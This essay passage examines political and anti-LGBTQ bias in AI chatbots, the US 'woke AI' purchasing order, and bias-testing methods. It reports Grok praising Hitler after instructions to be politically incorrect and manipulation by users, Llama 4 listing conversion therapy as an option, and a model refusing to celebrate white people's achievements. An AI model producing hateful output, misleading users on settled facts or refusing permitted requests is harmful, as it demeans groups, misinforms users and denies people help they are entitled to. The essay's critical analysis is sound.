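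Fried wrote that the order's definition of bias "points to supporting the government's own position on contentious issues, including DEI". The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* partly supports her reading. DEI is the only dogma it names. Its opening section says DEI includes distorting facts about race and sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Americans disagree about how far systemic racism explains inequality, and the order treats one side's concept as a defect in a model. It has no comparable list of right-wing ideas. In Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, said that "really DEI is the main one".

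But the order does not require a chatbot to argue against diversity programmes. Its ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, so a developer who secretly tuned a model to condemn such programmes would also break it. Fried's wording fits the examples well but overstates the rule itself.

The White House argued that Americans will increasingly learn from AI and need accurate answers from it. It cited Google's pictures of popes and Founding Fathers, a model that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races, and a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The pictures were inaccurate, the refusal would fail any test with paired prompts, and few people of any party would defend the answer about the apocalypse. The White House also presented the order as a choice the government makes as a buyer, since it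 leaves the private market alone and lets vendors satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

Disclosure is close to what Alexandra Reeve Givens had asked for at Davos in 2024. But her organization, the Center for Democracy and Technology, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could "weaponize". These positions are consistent, because disclosure lets the public judge a company's choices without giving officials a vague standard for punishing them. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) called the requirement a "time bomb" and predicted that other governments would make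 political demands too. It also noted that Missouri's attorney general had already targeted chatbots over answers critical of Trump.

### The purchasing guidance

Fried reported that the White House Office of Management and Budget had until November 20 to tell agencies how to apply the order. The office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks late. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle without its one-sided example, "such as DEI". Agencies must at least ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

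Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* listed the guidance as in force on that date. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

Hickok (2026) objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors may evaluate themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Her main example was Grok, which xAI had agreed in September 2025 to supply to the government for 18 months. She belongs to a coalition that called Grok "neither objective nor neutral", partly because it had repeated Holocaust denial talking points.

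Grok nevertheless scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test. A chatbot can write two equally good essays about healthcare and still bring up a conspiracy theory without being asked in another conversation, so an agency that relied only on paired prompts would miss the behaviour that worried Hickok.

### How the companies answered conservatives

Fried wrote that tech companies had been changing their policies to placate Republicans even before the order. Anthropic was under particular pressure. Sacks had accused it of pushing liberal ideology, and Roytburg reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". The company also pointed out that it had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office. One aim of the training was to prevent people from telling whether Claude was conservative or liberal from its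 answers.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* described feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. It also promoted settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's tone without changing the facts.

Conservatives continued to complain. David Bozell, president of the conservative watchdog Media Research Center, told Fox News that a new phase of media bias had begun. The story was about three major chatbots that had largely ignored a politician's offensive old Reddit posts. Comparing pairs of essays about policy would not reveal that kind of omission.

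### When the facts favour one side

Fried reported that several studies, which she did not name, had found that chatbots lean slightly left of center. She cautioned that, according to other studies, a model focused on accuracy can seem biased when the facts favour one side.

She is right in principle. A chatbot that says human activity is warming the climate will contradict more Republicans than Democrats. One that says nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity may annoy more people on the left. Neither answer is biased. Anthropic's test works poorly on such topics because its grader compares the evidence in the two essays. An honest chatbot that found strong evidence for one position and little for the other could fail, but could pass by padding the weaker essay. The Affordable Care Act is an easier case because both sides can draw on true facts.

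Accuracy probably explains only part of the leftward lean. Harrison (2025) described a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant, which makes it hard to attribute the complaint to Republicans disliking the facts. Many of the models could also take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted those responses.

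Chatbots also differ from one another. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested several for The Washington Post. Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. OpenAI and Google have access to much the same facts, so the difference more likely comes from how they train and tune their models.

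The researcher Thilo Hagendorff denies that a left lean is a fault. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, he argued that researchers who call it a problem are "actively arguing against AI alignment" and its goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. His argument might justify a chatbot's refusal to demean immigrants, but it can't justify a weaker essay against the Affordable Care Act, because arguing against the act harms nobody. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found merit in complaints from both sides: chatbots have tended to lean liberal, and pushing them to the right to please officials would also undermine trust.

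### Letting each side judge

Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI has proposed defining neutrality as "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. The most neutral answer is the one with the highest approval rate shared by all sides.

Suppose a chatbot drafts three answers about the Affordable Care Act. Eighty percent of the law's supporters approve of the first, but only 30 percent of its opponents do. Sixty percent of each group approve of the second, and 25 percent of each approve of the third. Stray's rule selects the second, because approval of the first is lopsided and approval of the third, though equal, is too low.

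This approach uses different judges from the companies' tests. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support", but a Claude grader can only estimate whether conservatives would recognize the description of theirs. Surveys are slow and expensive, so Stray suggests training a model to predict the responses, which would first require collecting enough real ones.

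Stray's rule still allows the winning answer to change minds, because he thinks better facts and arguments "should persuade". He expects the rule to favour rigorous answers as long as people on each side care about accuracy.

The claim that the 2020 election was stolen tests that assumption. Many people who believe it might reject an answer that set out their case and then explained why it is false. A vaguer answer could get more equal approval without being more accurate. Stray would leave out fringe positions, but millions of people hold this one. He offers the rule as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", and the courts and recounts have provided that knowledge about the 2020 election.

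## What has Fried reported about bias against LGBTQ people and other minorities?

On June 3, 2026, Fried interviewed Sarah Kate Ellis on stage at the Axios AI+ Summit in New York. Ellis runs GLAAD, an American group that has campaigned since 1985 for fair portrayals of LGBTQ people in the media and now also advises technology companies. Fried probably didn't write Axios' article about the interview, *GLAAD's CEO says AI bias puts LGBTQ+ people at risk*. PulseAugur's *GLAAD CEO*, a news aggregator's listing, names Josephine Walker as the writer. The next day's edition of AI+, which Morrone edited, led with nearly the same text.

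Fried is a former vice president of NLGJA, the LGBTQ journalists' association. She also served on its national board and entered the LGBT Journalists Hall of Fame in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum.

### Ellis's argument

Ellis told Fried that LGBTQ people, especially trans and nonbinary people, are under attack, and that AI models absorb the hostile rhetoric as they learn. Errors in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can then spread to products other companies build on the same models. She also warned that a chatbot can infer a user's sexuality, which is dangerous where homosexuality is a crime. She thought 1 percent of the money AI companies are raising would do a lot to fix the models.

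If a health insurer builds an advice service on a model that has picked up the false idea that being gay is a disorder, a father who asks about his gay son may be told this under the insurer's name. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) points out that a few models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic support thousands of apps. It overstates the danger when it claims that any hidden error "automatically spreads", because an insurer can add its own instructions and test the answers. But the insurer will only correct the errors it notices.

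Makers tune their chatbots after the initial training, so hostile training data alone doesn't determine what a chatbot will write. Ellis's argument therefore depends on what finished products produce.

### The Llama 4 answer

GLAAD's report mostly synthesizes other people's research. It describes only one test of GLAAD's own, from April 2025, which Fried was the first to report, in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). GLAAD's footnotes confirm her byline.

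Soon after Meta released Llama 4, promising it would "articulate both sides of a contentious issue", GLAAD asked the model about "unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy use this phrase for what they claim to treat, and LGBTQ people who are struggling with their sexuality also search for it. Llama's answer included the line "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy". All the major American medical and mental health organizations condemn the practice. Whether therapy can turn gay people straight is a question of fact, so presenting both sides misleads the person asking.

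The test shows that Llama 4 could give this answer, but not how often it did. In 2025 Fried wrote carefully that Llama was "making reference to" conversion therapy "in some queries". By 2026 GLAAD had changed this to "promoting", and Axios to "recommending". In the text GLAAD quotes, Llama lists conversion therapy as an option, which is more than a passing reference but less than a recommendation.

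GLAAD also gives no answer from an older Llama model for comparison, so it is unclear whether Meta's new policy caused the fault or whether Llama had learned it from its training data, as Ellis's argument would suggest. GLAAD cites Fried's article, and Axios later cited GLAAD's report, but they all rely on the same test.

Fried's article linked the finding to a wider dispute over Meta's policy. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the policy "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favor. Meta had justified it by saying that all leading models had historically leaned left. Fried countered by citing a 2023 university study in which Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested. That weakens Meta's claim about the past, but the study predates Llama 4.

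Meta also boasted that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of political and social questions, down from 7 percent. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI objected that refusals are an important part of a usable model. That is true for some requests, but a refusal would have done little for a frightened teenager who asked about same-sex attraction and needed to hear that conversion therapy is harmful and discredited.

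### Evidence from other researchers

GLAAD's report cites a 2024 UNESCO study, which found that Meta's Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70 percent of instances and OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 60 percent. One example was "The gay person was regarded as a freak". GLAAD admits that these findings are old, but it calls the models "2024-era" even though OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The numbers support Ellis's claim that models can learn hostility from their training data, but they are poor evidence about Claude or Gemini in 2026.

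Anyone can check whether newer models have the same problems by giving a current chatbot the old prompts and counting the hostile answers. GLAAD argues that outsiders cannot determine this because companies are secretive about training. It is partly right, since secrecy does make it hard to trace a fault to its cause.

The GLAAD report also covers stereotypes, citing a 2024 Wired finding that image and video generators tended to show LGBTQ people as young and white, with purple hair. It also cites a 2025 survey by the nonprofit LGBT Tech, in which 68 percent of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about bias in algorithms and 73 percent hoped that AI would help people find accurate and inclusive information. The survey did not test whether the algorithms were biased.

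GLAAD's most alarming claims are predictions. It writes that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, could exclude same-sex couples from housing searches, and that a system with poor safeguards could cause a couple to be denied a loan. Both are plausible, but GLAAD gives no example of either.

A more recent test comes from QueerAF, an LGBTQ news publisher. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reported in October that popular AI models framed trans people as medical or legal issues in 94 percent of responses. He quotes the phrase "a combination of biological, psychological, and social factors". The 94 percent figure depends heavily on the questions, because that phrase is a reasonable reply to someone who asks why some people are trans but would be out of place in a short story about a trans baker. A medical or legal framing also isn't always a fault, since a trans person may want to know how to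 get hormones or change a passport.

WinoQueer, an English-language benchmark from 2023, and related academic tests deal with this problem by comparing groups. Researchers ask LGBTQ people which stereotypes they have encountered. They then write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "Trans people are confused" and "Cisgender people are confused", and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. An unbiased model would assign the higher probability to the sentence about trans people in about half the pairs.

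*WinoQueer-NL* (2026) adapts this method to Dutch and tests each identity separately, which matters because a model could be fair to gay men and still repeat stereotypes about trans people. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) surveyed people about stereotypes based on gender identity, sexual orientation and the two combined, and about whether they had experienced discrimination from AI. Such tests reveal a model's associations better than a handful of chatbot answers can, but a well-tuned chatbot may have a hostile association and rarely express it.

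### Chatbots that guess who is gay

In 2024, Fried asked Sam Altman about governments that persecute gay people, and the discussion focused on what ChatGPT should be willing to say in those countries. Ellis asked what a chatbot learns about its users there. Models "can detect who you are by the questions you ask", she told Fried, and about 60 countries still criminalize homosexuality.

A man in one of those countries might ask a chatbot where to get an HIV test and how to meet other men. Even if he never writes that he is gay, the chatbot can infer it and store the inference with his account, and the police can demand his records from the company. Deleting the inference would not protect him if the company kept the chat, because a police officer who read it could draw the same conclusion. GLAAD cites a Stanford study which found that six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and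 Anthropic, use conversations for training by default, and that some keep them indefinitely. GLAAD gives no example of a chatbot's inference leading to an arrest.

On stage, Ellis asked for a way to opt out of sharing information. GLAAD's report goes further, saying companies should use identity-related information only if users have actively agreed. This is the better rule for the man in the example, because his protection from imprisonment shouldn't depend on finding a setting.

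Fried had reported on a related technology five years earlier, when she revealed in Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that the digital rights group Access Now was urging Spotify to abandon a patented method for detecting emotion, gender and age from speech. Access Now warned that software that sorts voices into male and female would probably misgender trans people and would force nonbinary people into a category that isn't theirs. It also feared that governments or hackers would seek the data. Fried noted that a patent doesn't mean a company intends to build the product.

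Spotify replied on April 15, 2021 that it had never used the technology and had "no plans to do so", according to Access Now (2021). GLAAD's 2026 report cites Fried's article and quotes the group's warning about a device that is always listening. It leaves out her caveat and Spotify's reply, so a reader could easily mistake an unused patent for a working product.

### GLAAD's recommendations and the response

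GLAAD asks AI companies to do five things:

- train models on accurate material about LGBTQ lives, with advice from LGBTQ experts
- check that AI agents treat people fairly before trusting them with job applications, housing or loans
- update moderation tools to catch new slurs without removing LGBTQ people's own posts, and leave final decisions about possible harm to humans
- collect and infer as little as possible about users' sexuality and gender identity
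- give independent researchers access to data, and pay outside experts for their advice

GLAAD gives such advice itself, so it has an interest in companies seeking more of it.

*GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*, published on June 17, called the recommendations "blunt and concrete". The article is best credited to Axios as a whole. The privacy rule is fairly concrete, but GLAAD's slogan for better training data, "Fix the foundation", sets no standard that a company could fail to meet. Axios mentioned the Llama 4 answer without saying that it was 14 months old. More usefully, it noted that GLAAD's first report on social media, in 2021, also only set out the problems, and that later editions graded the companies. To grade chatbots, GLAAD would have to ask each one the same questions and publish the results.

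Fairness and privacy can conflict. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk*, a response to the interview and the report, describes this as a problem the nonprofit has worked on for years. A bank that doesn't know which applicants are gay cannot check whether its software rejects them more often. GLAAD says the two aims reinforce each other, and that companies should avoid collecting identity data from users but deliberately include LGBTQ people in training data. That helps with training but not with checking the bank's decisions. To check them, the bank could submit invented applications that differ only in the sex of the applicant's spouse, so no real customer would have to reveal anything.

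The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization, quoted Ellis's statement that "Neutrality is no longer an option" and described GLAAD as wanting companies to censor homophobic speech while protecting gay expression. The statement was useful to critics at a time when the "woke AI" order made neutrality a condition of federal purchases. GLAAD can answer them well on conversion therapy, because following the medical evidence isn't taking a political side. But Ellis also objects to training data that presents "issues of equal rights" as controversial, and some of these issues are controversial. Americans disagree about whether trans women should compete in women's sport, and a chatbot that hid the disagreement would misinform its users, including trans users who want to know what their opponents think.

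Neither Axios article about Ellis and the report includes a reply from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Partnership on AI's members include technology companies and GLAAD, but it doesn't speak for the companies.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, X users shared posts in which Grok, xAI's "anti-woke" chatbot, praised Hitler and repeated "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about people with Jewish surnames. Axios covered the episode in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*, but the article does not carry Fried's byline. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) reported that Grok had also embraced the name "MechaHitler" and that xAI had temporarily taken the chatbot offline.

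Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. A statement on Grok's account said xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. On July 12 xAI apologized and said that outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

Others blamed Musk's own choices. Czopek reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Axios argued that Musk had made X more tolerant of extremists and then trained Grok on their posts.

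Musk's explanation best fits the worst exchange, in which a user invited a vile answer by asking which historical figure should deal with supposed "anti-white hate" and Grok chose Hitler. It fits less well with "every damn time", a phrase Grok had used hundreds of times, according to Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council. Axios's account explains where Grok could have learned the meme, but Grok had been learning from X long before that week, so the new instructions fit the timing better. Probably the training data supplied the antisemitism and the instructions made Grok more likely to express it.

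Google and xAI both tried to correct a bias they saw in AI and produced something indefensible, but they reacted differently. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months. Musk released Grok 4, an update planned before the scandal, the day after Grok praised Hitler.
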